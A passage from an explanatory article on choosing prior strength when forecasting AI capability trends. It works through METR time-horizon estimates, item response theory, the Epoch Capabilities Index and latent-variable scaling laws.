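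Del Negro and Schorfheide made forecasts from 90 dates between 1975 and 1997, using 80 quarters of data each time. Accuracy improved as λ rose from zero, changed little between about 0.5 and 5, and fell sharply as λ approached infinity. The theory was therefore useful as a prior even though it was too simple to forecast well on its own. The best λ was larger for long-range forecasts, because those depend on powers of the VAR's coefficients, which magnify estimation errors.

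They also compared the theory with the Minnesota prior, a popular statistical prior that pulls each series towards a random walk. The theory's forecasts of output growth and inflation were better by 1% to 1.5% at short range and by substantially more beyond two years. Its interest-rate forecasts were slightly worse at most ranges.

### The time-horizon trend at different strengths

METR's January 2026 estimates give a simple example from AI. The doubling time of 196 days since 2019 corresponds to 1.86 doublings a year, which will serve as the structure. The doubling time of 89 days since 2024 corresponds to 4.12 doublings a year, which will serve as the data. If the real and artificial observations are equally informative about the slope, the weighted average gives these forecasts:

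| λ | Doublings a year | Doubling time | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.12 | 89 days | 303-fold |
| 0.25 | 3.67 | 100 days | 162-fold |
| 1 | 2.99 | 122 days | 63-fold |
| 4 | 2.31 | 158 days | 25-fold |
| Infinite | 1.86 | 196 days | 13-fold |

Changing λ from 0.25 to 4 reduces the two-year forecast by a factor of more than six.

The example is only an illustration, because the series since 2019 includes the models released since 2024. Using it as a prior for those models counts them twice. A proper prior would use only the earlier models, or evidence from outside the series. The estimated trend also changes as new models are added. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* reports a doubling time of about 188 days for the whole series with models up to April 2026.

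Forecasters who choose a starting date for a trend implicitly make a similar choice. METR's doubling time since 2023 is 131 days, or 2.79 doublings a year. The weighted average gives the same slope at λ = 1.4.

### Marginal likelihood

Del Negro and Schorfheide chose λ by maximising the *marginal likelihood*, which is the probability of the observed data averaged over all the curves in the prior:

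p(y | λ) = ∫ p(y | f)·p(f | λ) df

A very strong prior scores badly if the data depart from the structure, and a very weak one scores badly because it spreads its probability over many curves that do not fit. By the chain rule of probability, the logarithm of p(y | λ) is the sum of the log scores of one-step-ahead forecasts, in which the model predicts each observation from the ones before it. The method therefore selects the strength that would have produced the best short-range forecasts within the sample.

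In their application, the selected λ was usually about 0.6, equivalent to 48 artificial observations. The marginal likelihood was nearly flat for λ between 0.5 and 2, roughly the range in which one-quarter-ahead forecasts later proved most accurate.

For a single slope the answer has a simple formula. Let u be the standard error of the data's slope, and let Δ = b₁ − b₀ be its distance from the structure's slope. An artificial sample λ times as large as the real one amounts to a Gaussian prior with mean b₀ and variance u²/λ. Before seeing the data, the forecaster would expect b₁ to have a variance of u²(1 + 1/λ) around b₀. The likelihood of the observed gap is highest when this variance equals Δ², which gives

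λ = u² / (Δ² − u²)

If Δ is no larger than u, the noise alone can explain the gap and the best λ is infinite.

In the time-horizon example, Δ is 2.26 doublings a year. The best λ is 0.05 if u is 0.5, 0.24 if u is 1, and 3.6 if u is 2. The corresponding two-year forecasts are 260-fold, 164-fold and 26-fold, so the forecast depends heavily on u, the noise in the recent slope. METR gives no interval for that slope. Its 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which implies a standard error of about 0.3 doublings a year. The error in the recent slope is probably larger because it rests on fewer models. METR's changes to its tasks and set of models also moved the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, a difference of 0.77 doublings a year. A value of u between 0.5 and 1 therefore seems reasonable.

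Even when u is known, one gap provides little information about λ. If u is 1, λ values of 0.05 and 1 both have more than 70% of the maximum likelihood, but they give two-year forecasts of 261-fold and 63-fold. The marginal likelihood also depends on the assumed noise. If several models share an error, for instance because the tasks suited all of them, a forecaster who treats the errors as independent underestimates u. The shared error then counts as error in the structure, and the formula weakens the prior too much.

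### A prior on the strength

Instead of selecting one λ, a forecaster can give it a probability distribution of its own, called a *hyperprior*, and average the forecasts:

p(f | y) = ∫ p(f | y, λ)·p(λ | y) dλ, with p(λ | y) ∝ p(y | λ)·p(λ)

This carries the uncertainty about λ into the forecast. Suppose u is 1 and strengths of 0.25, 1 and 4 start with equal probability. The gap between the slopes changes the probabilities of the three strengths to 46%, 34% and 20%. The average slope is 3.17 doublings a year, or 81-fold growth in two years. The predictive distribution is wider than it would be at any one of the three strengths with the same noise.

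Del Negro and Schorfheide saw little benefit in averaging, because all the values of λ with appreciable probability gave very similar predictions. In the time-horizon example the predictions differ more, so averaging is safer than selection. However, the result then depends heavily on the hyperprior. A forecaster who starts with probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60% for the same three strengths ends with probabilities of 17%, 38% and 45%, and a forecast of 49-fold growth. Averaging over λ accounts for the forecaster's uncertainty about how wrong the structure is, but a short series cannot remove it.

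### Cross-validation and forecast risk

*Cross-validation* leaves out part of the data, fits the model to the rest and scores the prediction of the missing part. The usual version leaves out one observation at a time and chooses the λ that maximises

CV(λ) = Σ log p(yᵢ | all observations except yᵢ, λ)

Cross-validation relies less on the assumed prior and noise than the marginal likelihood does, because it scores only the predictions. But for a trend, it usually tests interpolation instead of the extrapolation that a forecast needs. Most of the omitted points have neighbours on both sides, so a flexible fit can predict them well, and a weak prior looks better than it would in extrapolation.

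Leaving out the end of the series is closer to the real task of forecasting. González-Casasús and Schorfheide (2026), in *Misspecification-Robust Shrinkage and Selection for VAR Forecasts and IRFs*, note that early users of the Minnesota prior and of priors from economic theory set the prior's strength this way. Their own method instead estimates forecast error from the full sample and assumes that the VAR is slightly wrong.

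The single slope shows the trade-off behind the method. If D is the true slope's distance from b₀, the expected squared error of the weighted average is

(λ²·D² + u²) / (1 + λ)²

The term with D² is the error from trusting a wrong structure, and the term with u² is the error from noise in the data. The total is smallest at λ = u²/D². We don't know D, but because the observed gap Δ includes the noise, Δ² − u² is an unbiased estimate of D². Substituting this estimate for D² gives the same λ as maximizing the marginal likelihood.

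In a real VAR the two methods can disagree. The marginal likelihood rewards one-step-ahead predictions, while González-Casasús and Schorfheide's *prediction criterion* addresses the forecast the user wants, say six quarters ahead:

PC(λ) = T × (mean squared error of h-step forecasts within the sample) + 2 × (covariance penalty)

T is the number of observations and h is the number of steps ahead. The penalty corrects for a model's tendency to fit its own sample better than it predicts new data. It is large when the estimates closely follow the noise in the sample, and a stronger prior reduces it. The user calculates the criterion separately for each h. The user also uses it to choose how many past periods the VAR includes and whether to forecast h steps directly or one step at a time.

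They compared the two methods on simulated economies with 250 quarters of data. When the VAR was correctly specified, the marginal likelihood had the lower error in all 12 cases, usually by a modest amount. For misspecified VARs, they conclude that their approach gives substantially lower errors, but the individual results are mixed:

| Simulated economy | Forecast range | Cases where the prediction criterion had the lower error |
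|---|---|---|
| 7 variables | 2 quarters | 4 of 6 |
| 7 variables | 6 quarters | 5 of 6 |
| 20 variables | 2 quarters | 0 of 6 |
| 20 variables | 6 quarters | 4 of 6 |

The advantage appears mainly at the longer range, where repeated one-step forecasts can compound a small error in the model. For forecasts two quarters ahead with 20 variables, the marginal likelihood did better in every case, and by a wide margin in two.

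The criterion is also noisy. In one simulated design, the λ with the lowest error was about 0.3, but in most samples the chosen λ was between 0.1 and 1. Across that range, the time-horizon forecast would fall from 228-fold growth to 63-fold. More data did not narrow the spread, because the model errors that González-Casasús and Schorfheide study are too small for any sample to measure precisely. They designed the criterion for central forecasts and have no formal results for intervals, so a λ that gives a good central forecast may still give a poor log score.

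### Priors that weaken when the data disagree

With a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, the estimate moves the same fraction of the way towards the structure however far away the data are. At λ = 1 it covers half the gap, whether the gap is 0.2 doublings a year or 20. But a forecaster may want to trust the structure when the data roughly agree with it and abandon it when they clearly do not. A *robust mixture* does this by combining a tight prior with a vague one:

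p(f) = (1 − w)·p_tight(f) + w·p_vague(f)

The posterior odds of the vague part against the tight part equal the prior odds, w/(1 − w), times the ratio of their marginal likelihoods.

Suppose both parts centre the slope on 1.86 doublings a year, with a standard deviation of 0.3 for the tight part and 2 for the vague part, and w is 10%. The table shows the results for different measured slopes.

| Measured slope | Standard error | Probability of the vague part | Estimated slope |
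|---|---|---|---|
| 2.40 | 0.5 | 4% | 2.02 |
| 4.12 | 0.5 | 97% | 3.94 |
| 4.12 | 1.0 | 25% | 2.45 |

A measured slope of 2.40 barely changes the estimate from the structure, whereas a slope of 4.12 nearly replaces it. With the tight prior alone, the estimate in the second row would be 2.46. The bottom row shows the method's weakness. With a standard error of 1 instead of 0.5, the mixture attributes most of the same disagreement to noise. If the forecaster underestimates the standard error, a few unusual measurements can lead them to discard a sound structure.

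Simpson, Rue and colleagues (2014), in *Penalising model component complexity*, build a similar tendency into a single prior. They treat the flexible model as an extension of a simple *base model* and make each version less probable the further it departs from the base. They measure the departure with the KL divergence, and the user sets the scale of the penalty. For a Gaussian discrepancy with standard deviation s, the base model is s = 0, where the curve follows the structure exactly. The square root of the KL divergence is then proportional to s, and a constant rate of penalty gives an exponential prior:

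p(s) = r·exp(−r·s)

The user sets r by stating how likely a large departure is. If the probability that s exceeds 1 doubling a year is 5%, then r = −ln(0.05)/1 = 3.0, and the median of s is 0.23. The most probable value of s is zero, so the prior favours the structure, but it still gives a probability of about 0.5% that the true slope lies at least 2.26 doublings a year from the structure. A Gaussian prior with the same variance would give about two in a million.

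If the base model is a single exact curve, the KL divergence from it to any wider distribution is infinite, so the calculation has to treat s = 0 as a limit. *Wasserstein complexity penalization priors* (2023) instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. For the Gaussian discrepancy that distance is s, which gives the same exponential prior.

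Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Some comments about "Penalising model component complexity"*, object that terms such as "base model" are conceptual, not mathematical. They doubt that the principle extends beyond specific models and fear that it may only expand a forecaster's first guess into a larger family of priors. The objection applies to capability trends because a forecaster could use either the 196-day trend or the 131-day trend as the base model, and the method gives no rule for choosing between them. That choice determines which trend the prior pulls the forecast toward, while the penalty controls the distance from that trend.

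### Discounting the data

The methods so far adjust the prior. A forecaster can also *temper* the likelihood by raising it to a power ζ between 0 and 1:

p(f | y) ∝ p(y | f)^ζ · p(f)

With independent observations, this has the effect of shrinking the sample from T observations to ζT. It widens the posterior, which seems appropriate when the model is wrong, but it also increases the relative weight of the prior. For the single slope,

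b = (λ·b₀ + ζ·b₁) / (λ + ζ)

In the time-horizon example with λ = 1, halving the weight of the likelihood gives 2.61 doublings a year, or 37-fold growth in two years. Halving the weight of the prior instead gives 3.37 doublings a year, or 107-fold growth over the same period. Either change raises the variance of the slope estimate by a third, so the slope is equally uncertain in both forecasts, but their centres are very different.

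Whether to discount the prior or the likelihood depends on which one contains the doubtful assumption. When a forecaster fits a power law with vague priors on its constants, the power law is part of the likelihood, so tempering the likelihood is a reasonable response to doubts about it. When a forecaster combines a structured prior with a flexible fit, the structure is part of the prior, so tempering would increase the influence of the doubtful assumption. Tempering still makes sense in that case if the doubt is about the measurements, for example because the models' scores share errors that the likelihood treats as independent.

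Huber and Marcellino (2023), in *Coarsened Bayesian VARs*, apply a version of tempering that Miller and Dunson proposed in 2018. Ordinary Bayesian inference assumes that the model could have generated the data exactly as observed. A *coarsened* posterior assumes only that the observed data are close to some ideal data that the model could have generated. If the KL divergence measures closeness, and the allowed distance has an exponential prior with rate α, the result is approximately a tempered posterior with

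ζ = α / (α + T)

The effective sample size ζT never exceeds α, however much data the forecaster collects, so the posterior cannot become arbitrarily narrow around a wrong answer. In the second section's example of a curve that missed the true loss by 0.05, a hundredfold increase in runs made the forecast so narrow that its log score fell to −8.8. If α were four times the original number of runs, the standard deviation would level off near 0.05, and the log score would be 1.6. But this α works well only because it keeps the standard deviation close to the size of the error, which the forecaster would not know.

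Huber and Marcellino tested the method on simulated economies, where they could compare the estimated effects of economic shocks with the true ones. The table gives the average error relative to the same model without coarsening, so values below 1 are improvements. The last column uses their automatic rule for choosing α, which balances fit against complexity.

| Simulated economy | α = 25 | α = 75 | α = 250 | α = 1,000 | Automatic |
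|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the model | 3.04 | 1.82 | 1.24 | 1.08 | 1.66 |
| Has occasional extreme shocks | 1.21 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Has randomly changing coefficients | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Depends on 30 omitted variables | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.76 |

Coarsening can halve the error when the model is wrong, but it can also triple the error when the model is correct. The automatic rule kept most of the benefit but still raised the error of a correct model by two-thirds.

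Huber and Marcellino's forecasts of American data from 2001 to 2021 show the role of the prior more directly. In a model with three variables, setting α = 25 cut the average error of one-month interest-rate forecasts by 57%. They explain that the prior dominated and kept the forecasts close to the most recent rate, which suited a period when rates stayed near zero. For unemployment, the same setting reduced the average error by 13%, but the average log score fell by almost 7, partly because of extreme changes during the pandemic. Tempering therefore helped where the prior suited the data. If the prior for time horizons assumed the 196-day trend but the recent acceleration were real, tempering would push the forecast away from the truth.

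### Model averaging and stacking

A forecaster may also have several structures, such as a power law with a high floor and one with a low floor. *Bayesian model averaging* combines their predictive distributions, with weights equal to the posterior probabilities of the models:

w_k ∝ p(M_k)·p(y | M_k)

Each of these weights is the probability that a given candidate generated the data, assuming that one of them did. If none did, the weights do not converge to a useful mixture. As data accumulate, nearly all the weight usually goes to the candidate with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution, even if that candidate is only slightly closer than the others.

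*Stacking*, which Yao, Vehtari and colleagues extended to predictive distributions in 2018, instead chooses the weights that make the combined forecast as accurate as possible on omitted observations. It maximises

Σᵢ log Σ_k w_k·p(yᵢ | all observations except yᵢ, M_k)

The weights must be non-negative and add up to one. A weight isn't the probability that its model is true, so several wrong models can keep positive weight indefinitely if their mixture predicts better than any single one.

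The high-floor and low-floor curves from the first section show the difference between model averaging and stacking. Suppose the true curve has a floor of 1.95 and passes through the same losses at C = 1 and C = 100. At C = 10 the true loss is 2.512, while the high-floor curve gives 2.501 and the low-floor curve 2.536. With noise of 0.05, a hundred runs at C = 10 that average 2.512 favour the high floor by about 5,000 to 1. Model averaging then forecasts a loss of 2.016 at C = 10^6, with almost no weight on anything lower. With many runs, stacking gives the high floor about 70% of the weight and the low floor 30%, so its average forecast is 1.970, closer to the true loss of 1.975.

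Stacking does well here because the true curve lies between the candidates in similar proportions at C = 10 and C = 10^6. If the true curve levelled off at C = 1,000 at a loss of 2.1, the runs at C = 10 would give the same weights, and both methods would forecast too low a loss. Stacking also needs enough held-out observations to estimate the weights. With only a dozen models in a capability series, a single surprising release could change the weights considerably, so equal weights may be safer.

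### Strength beyond the observed range

All these methods use only the data and the forecaster's assumptions, so they give the same λ, mixture weights and tempering whether the curve follows a power law forever or breaks just beyond the largest run. A strong prior is right in the first case but badly wrong in the second. A strength tuned within the observed range reflects how wrong the structure has been there, so applying it further out assumes that the structure will remain about as reliable.

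This assumption is sometimes wrong in a predictable direction. The best strength for a slope was u²/D², the variance of the estimate divided by the square of the structure's error. Both usually grow at longer range, and the best λ depends on which grows faster. In Del Negro and Schorfheide's forecasts the variance grew faster, so a stronger prior worked better at longer range. If a capability trend tends to drift away from its old slope, the squared error may grow faster, and a weaker prior would then work better at longer range.

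Forecasters can get some evidence about this by holding out larger scales and tuning λ on them. Suppose a ladder runs from C = 1 to C = 10^4 and the target is C = 10^6. The forecaster fits the model to runs up to C = 100 with several values of λ, and scores each version on the runs at C = 10^4. Both the test and the forecast then extend a hundredfold beyond the data. Repeating the test with smaller gaps shows whether the structure's errors grow with distance, as they did for the Chinchilla law when researchers held back the largest runs. The log score is better than the average error for choosing λ, because λ also affects the width of the forecast.

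The test cannot detect a change that first occurs above C = 10^4. It also needs enough data below the cut to fit the model. That is feasible for a ladder, where several model families can provide separate tests. The seven-year time-horizon series allows at most three non-overlapping two-year tests, and the earliest would have very few models to fit. Three results cannot determine λ with any precision, though they could rule out a prior so strong that its forecasts were badly wrong every time.

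When the data cannot settle λ, the forecaster can report results for several values. Del Negro, Schorfheide and colleagues (2004) use λ in a related way in *On the Fit and Forecasting Performance of New-Keynesian Models*. They gradually relax the restrictions on a larger economic model and track how well it fits and forecasts, which shows how much the theory reduces accuracy. A capability forecaster can publish a table like the time-horizon one above, with the marginal likelihood or held-out score for each row. Readers who trust the long-run trend more or less than the forecaster does can then find the estimate that fits their view.

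If a decision depends on a threshold, the forecaster can also report the prior strength at which the decision changes. Suppose a company would tighten its safeguards if it expected time horizons to grow more than a hundredfold in two years. That growth requires 3.32 doublings a year, which the weighted average gives at λ = 0.55. The company then has to judge whether the trend since 2019 deserves more or less than about half the weight of the data since 2024. The marginal-likelihood formula gives a λ below 0.55 whenever the standard error of the recent slope is less than about 1.3 doublings a year, so on that criterion the company would tighten its safeguards unless the recent measurements are noisier than METR's figures suggest. Someone who expects the recent acceleration to be temporary could still reasonably choose a higher λ, because the existing measurements do not cover the next two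 years.

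## Priors in the models that measure capability

A time horizon is an estimate read from a curve fitted to an AI system's successes and failures. A curve with the wrong shape can distort these estimates, and therefore the capability trend fitted to them. Tuning the strength of a prior on the trend does not correct this, because the tuning treats the distorted estimates as data.

### Ability and difficulty

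Most capability measures are a form of *item response theory* (IRT), which psychologists use to score exams. It estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the test items together, from successes and failures. In a basic version,

p(success) = σ(k·(a − d))

where a is the test-taker's ability, d is the item's difficulty, k sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is the logistic function. With k = 1, a test-taker succeeds half the time on an item whose difficulty equals their ability, 73% of the time on an item one unit easier, and 88% of the time on an item two units easier.

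We can't observe a or d directly, so fitting the model means finding the values that make the recorded results most probable. An item that strong test-takers fail therefore gets a high difficulty. The scale has no natural zero or unit, because the probabilities stay the same if we add 5 to every ability and difficulty, or if we double every ability and difficulty and halve k.

METR gives the scale a unit by assuming that a task's difficulty is the logarithm of the time it takes a skilled human. Ability is then the logarithm of the time horizon, and k becomes the slope β in METR's curve. Nguyen and Fithian call this *capability anchoring* and cite the Lexile Framework for reading as a precedent. The anchor makes the results easy to understand, but it is a strong assumption, because it implies that lengthening a task from one minute to two adds as much difficulty as lengthening it from eight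 hours to sixteen, and that any two tasks that take people equally long are equally hard for AI.

### METR's March 2026 revision

METR fits h and β separately for each AI system. Until March 2026 the fit also included a penalty proportional to β², which has the same effect as a Gaussian prior on the slope centred on zero. A slope of zero would mean that success does not depend on task length. The penalty, which METR describes as a mistake, made every curve a little too shallow. Strong systems succeed at most of the tasks in the suite, so a shallower curve through their results reaches 50% at a longer task length, which made their horizons too high. For weak systems the penalty tended to lower the 50% horizon. Removing it cut recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR's January estimates, including the 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, predate the correction.

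The shape of the curve matters most for systems near the limit of the task suite. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's curve gives a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Those two values imply a β of about 0.6 and a 37% success rate on a 30-hour task. The suite has no tasks longer than that, so it contains little evidence about where the curve falls towards zero, and results on short tasks largely determine the slope.

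To demonstrate the problem, METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower. Removing those failures made it steeper, which lowered the 50% horizon and raised the 80% horizon to over two hours.

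A penalty that pulled each system's slope towards zero was harmful, but METR then found that the same kind of penalty helped when it pulled slopes towards the average of similar systems. Predictions for task families left out of the fit kept improving as the pull got stronger. They were best in the limit where all systems share one slope, which is equivalent to an infinitely strong prior. This shared-slope version also predicted better than the other curves METR tried, including curves with thicker tails and several flexible fits.

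The table shows how some of these choices affect the estimated horizon of Opus 4.6. The noise adjustment allows for errors in the human task times. METR added extra random error to the times, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to the case with no error.

| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Separate slopes | 12.0 hours | 1.2 hours |
| One shared slope | 8.4 hours | 1.6 hours |
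| Separate slopes, adjusted for noise | 7.6 hours | 1.3 hours |
| One shared slope, adjusted for noise | 7.9 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Separate slopes, private tasks only | 7.2 hours | 0.9 hours |
| Separate slopes, private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5.3 hours | 1.0 hours |

All the 50% estimates lie inside METR's published interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR considers the selection of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. The drop to 7.2 hours comes almost entirely from a few public AI-research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4.5. The noise adjustment is an extrapolation and very uncertain, but it brings the separate-slope and shared-slope estimates much closer together.

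### A curved relation between human time and difficulty

Most of these versions either still assume that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time or fit a separate flexible curve to each system. Nguyen and Fithian fit one flexible curve shared across all the systems. They used METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, and their baseline was the version with one shared slope.

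Their first model replaces the straight line with a monotone spline f, a smooth curve that can bend but never fall:

p(success) = σ(β·(a − f(log t)))

The 50% horizon is the human time t at which f(log t) equals the system's ability a. METR had previously tried a separate monotone spline for each system, but these did not beat the baseline. Sharing the spline means all 26 systems provide evidence about its shape.

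Their second model also allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty:

d = f(log t) + family effect + task effect

Similar tasks share a family effect, and each task also has its own task effect. Both effects are Gaussian with mean zero, and their variances can change with task length. The spline is therefore the prior mean for each task's difficulty. The AI systems' results move the estimate away from the spline, so a task that strong systems keep failing ends up with an estimated difficulty above it.

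The second model also handles repeated runs differently. If runs were independent, the baseline would predict that about 60% of the sets of runs by one system on one task have the same result every time. The actual figure is 83%. Eight runs on one task therefore provide much less information than eight runs on different tasks. Nguyen and Fithian allow for this by drawing a separate success probability for each system-task pair from a beta distribution, a flexible distribution over values between zero and one. Statisticians call the extra variation *overdispersion*.

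To compare the models, they divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each model to four groups and scored its predictions for the fifth. Keeping families together stops a model from gaining an advantage by seeing near-copies of the test tasks. They used four scores:

- the log score
- the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the result
- two scores that depend only on the estimated 50% and 80% horizons.

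Nguyen and Fithian calculated each score with three ways of weighting the tasks and families, which gave 12 metrics. Both new models had better point estimates than the baseline on all 12, but these are not independent tests because they reuse the same results. They also calculated 80% and 95% intervals for the differences, treating the 79 families as the independent units. Most intervals include zero when the comparison is made separately for each AI system, so the evidence for the new models comes from pooling the systems.

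Much of the improvement came from systems that METR estimated to have horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 period. This is because the fitted spline is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes. For AI systems, 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult than 2-minute tasks, whereas elsewhere difficulty rose roughly in line with the logarithm of time. Some of the new horizons for these systems fall outside METR's 95% intervals. The curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the correction changes the earlier part of the trend more than the latest estimates.

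Where the spline is flat, horizons rise quickly without much gain in ability. Going from 2 to 30 minutes takes 3.9 doublings. If ability improves at a rate that normally doubles the horizon every 196 days, this takes about 25 months, but it takes only five if the spline is a fifth as steep there. A forecaster who saw only the horizons might report a burst of progress. Nguyen and Fithian therefore warn that a jump from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

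They also found that the abilities from their second model almost reproduce METR's original plot. When they rescaled the abilities with two constants to fit the logarithms of METR's horizons, the R² was 0.996 (1 would be perfect). The abilities match METR's horizons more closely than the second model's own horizons do. They argue that this is because METR's straight line is nearly right over the whole suite, and a system's estimated ability depends on every task it attempted, so the flat stretch has little influence. METR's plot may therefore track ability well even where it misjudges the length of task a system can do.

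A forecast of horizons beyond 30 hours assumes that ability will keep rising and that difficulty will keep increasing with the logarithm of human time at the same rate as it does for shorter tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why longer tasks should preserve that rate. Even with steady gains in ability, horizons would grow faster over another flat stretch of difficulty and slower over a steep one.

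### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The anchor also means that METR needs a human time for every task, either measured or estimated by an expert. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combine ordinary benchmarks instead. Epoch AI uses their method, with a different scale, for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The method models the score of AI model m on benchmark b as

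score = σ(k_b·(a_m − d_b))

This approach has the same form as IRT, but it uses a model's average score on a whole benchmark because results on individual questions are often unavailable. The data were 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. Ho and colleagues estimated the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by least squares, with a mild penalty on large values. They fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero and its slope to one.

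Joint estimation lets us compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 2. Model A scores 60% on the old one, model B scores 90% on the old one and 20% on the new one, and model C scores 50% on the new one. B is then 0.90 units above A on the old benchmark and 0.69 below C on the new one, so C is 1.59 above A. If B had scored 95% on the old benchmark, the gap between A and C would be 1.96. A few percentage points near the top of a benchmark can therefore change the estimated gap a lot, and the size of the change depends on the assumed S-shape.

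The fit uses neither release dates nor training compute, so it doesn't assume any trend over time. When Ho and colleagues later plotted the best models' abilities against release date, they found a roughly linear rise of 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The fit also allows the pace to change. A line with one break puts the change in April 2024, with the slope increasing from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But on simulated data with no acceleration, the same procedure detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

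The abilities also agree fairly well with METR's measurements. A linear fit of the logarithm of the time horizon against ability had an R² of 0.85. The fit gives time horizons of 3.8 minutes for GPT-4 and about three hours for GPT-5, while METR's January estimates are 3.5 minutes and about 3.6 hours.

The method's main assumption is that a single number describes a model, but Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without changing the questions. The method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have scored well on them and scores near zero provide little information about the midpoint.

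### Four skills and an ordering of human groups

People fit a single scale even less well than AI models do. Most people find abstract visual puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions very hard, while many AI models show the reverse pattern. A Bayesian version of the index from 2026 therefore gives each test-taker four abilities, which its developers label fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering. Each benchmark has a weight for every skill, and the predicted score is

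score = g + (1 − g)·σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ − d)

where g is the score from random guessing. The test-takers include nine human groups, from average people to committees of experts.

The extra skills leave much less data per unknown, and only 6% of the combinations of test-taker and benchmark have scores. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the fitting program settled on two different sets of skills. The developers added two priors. One is a partial ordering of the human groups, which requires domain experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists on every skill, and a committee to be at least as good as one of its members. It does not rank every pair of groups or specify the size of any gap. The ordering is needed because average people and experts have mostly taken different tests.

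The ordering alone still left two solutions. The runs agreed on the skills only after the developers added a soft prior that each new release in a model series improves on the last, by more if more time has passed. Together the two priors raised the total log score on left-out results by about 107 ± 18. But four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six, mainly on agentic capabilities, and fit the scores equally well. Depending on the placement, the projected dates at which AI overtakes each group differ by months to years.

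The second prior assumes part of the trend that readers may want to learn from the index. Nobody has tested the leading models on the older question-answering benchmarks since about mid-2024, so their estimated improvement in the skill these benchmarks measure comes mostly from the prior. The developers therefore left that skill out of their forecasts.

### Putting model size into the measurement

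Other researchers link ability to the resources used in training. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, starts from factor analysis, in which a few hidden abilities, or *factors*, explain the scores on many tests and each test has its own error. Earlier studies of this kind found one dominant factor in language models' scores. Kearns suspected that it was mostly a stand-in for model size, and proposed a *structured capabilities model* in which size affects the abilities and the abilities affect the scores:

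ability = w·log(number of parameters) + remainder

converted score = weighted sum of abilities + test-specific error

The conversion undoes the S-shape of the scores and accounts for guessing. In Bayesian terms, the first equation gives each ability a prior mean that rises with the logarithm of size.

Kearns fitted four versions to the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 reasoning tests, covering each combination of including or omitting model size and the S-shaped conversion. With neither, one factor explained 72% of the variation that the tests share. With both, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that including size shows the general factor to be an illusion. However, the version with the conversion but without size gave 41%, 37% and 14%, so the conversion removed the dominant factor and adding size made almost no difference.

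The evidence on fit is also mixed. Adding size to the converted version improved the Akaike information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, from 222,038 to 218,743 (lower is better), but measures of absolute fit got slightly worse. One likely reason is the added assumption that size affects each test only through the five factors.

Kearns then estimated abilities from 18 of the question sets and used them to predict the top fifth of scores on the remaining one. The structured model was compared with size alone and with an *observational scaling law*, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2024. The observational law obtains abilities from principal components, which summarize the scores without allowing for test-specific error. The average squared error was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for the observational law and 3.561 for size alone. The difference between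 the first two was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it comes from a single set of questions about sequences of events. Without that set, the averages are 0.89 for the structured model and 0.99 for the observational law. So abilities clearly predict better than size alone, but the evidence for this particular way of including size is weak.

### Families of models with shared slopes

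Size alone also ignores differences in how developers train their models. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, give each family of models its own starting level on each skill:

ability = family effect + b₁·log N + b₂·log D + b₃·log N·log D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, as in the Chinchilla law. The family effects have a Gaussian prior centred on zero, and the slopes are the same for every family. The data cover 285 models from 170 families on 12 benchmarks. Families average fewer than two models each, which is too few to estimate separate slopes for each family.

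Cai and colleagues chose four skills and tied each to one benchmark to give it a clear meaning. The table gives the estimated slopes, with standard errors in brackets.

| Skill | Parameters (b₁) | Tokens (b₂) | Product (b₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.432 (0.051) | 0.774 (0.086) | 0.026 (0.024) |
| Following instructions | 0.190 (0.055) | 0.324 (0.088) | 0.154 (0.034) |
| Common sense | 0.840 (0.064) | 0.384 (0.076) | −0.039 (0.015) |
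| Logic and language | 0.656 (0.107) | 0.445 (0.154) | 0.010 (0.050) |

Mathematics depends more on the amount of training data, and common sense more on model size.

The framework also gives prediction intervals for untested models. The program draws the slopes and other constants from their estimated distribution, a family effect from its posterior, and then a score from a beta distribution around the predicted value. It repeats this many times and takes the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. Cai and colleagues tested the intervals on larger models, such as Qwen-2-72B, from families whose smaller models were in the training data. They report that nearly all the intervals contained the real scores. Most were narrow, but those for GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MuSR (reasoning about stories) were wide, because scores on those benchmarks do not rise consistently with size.

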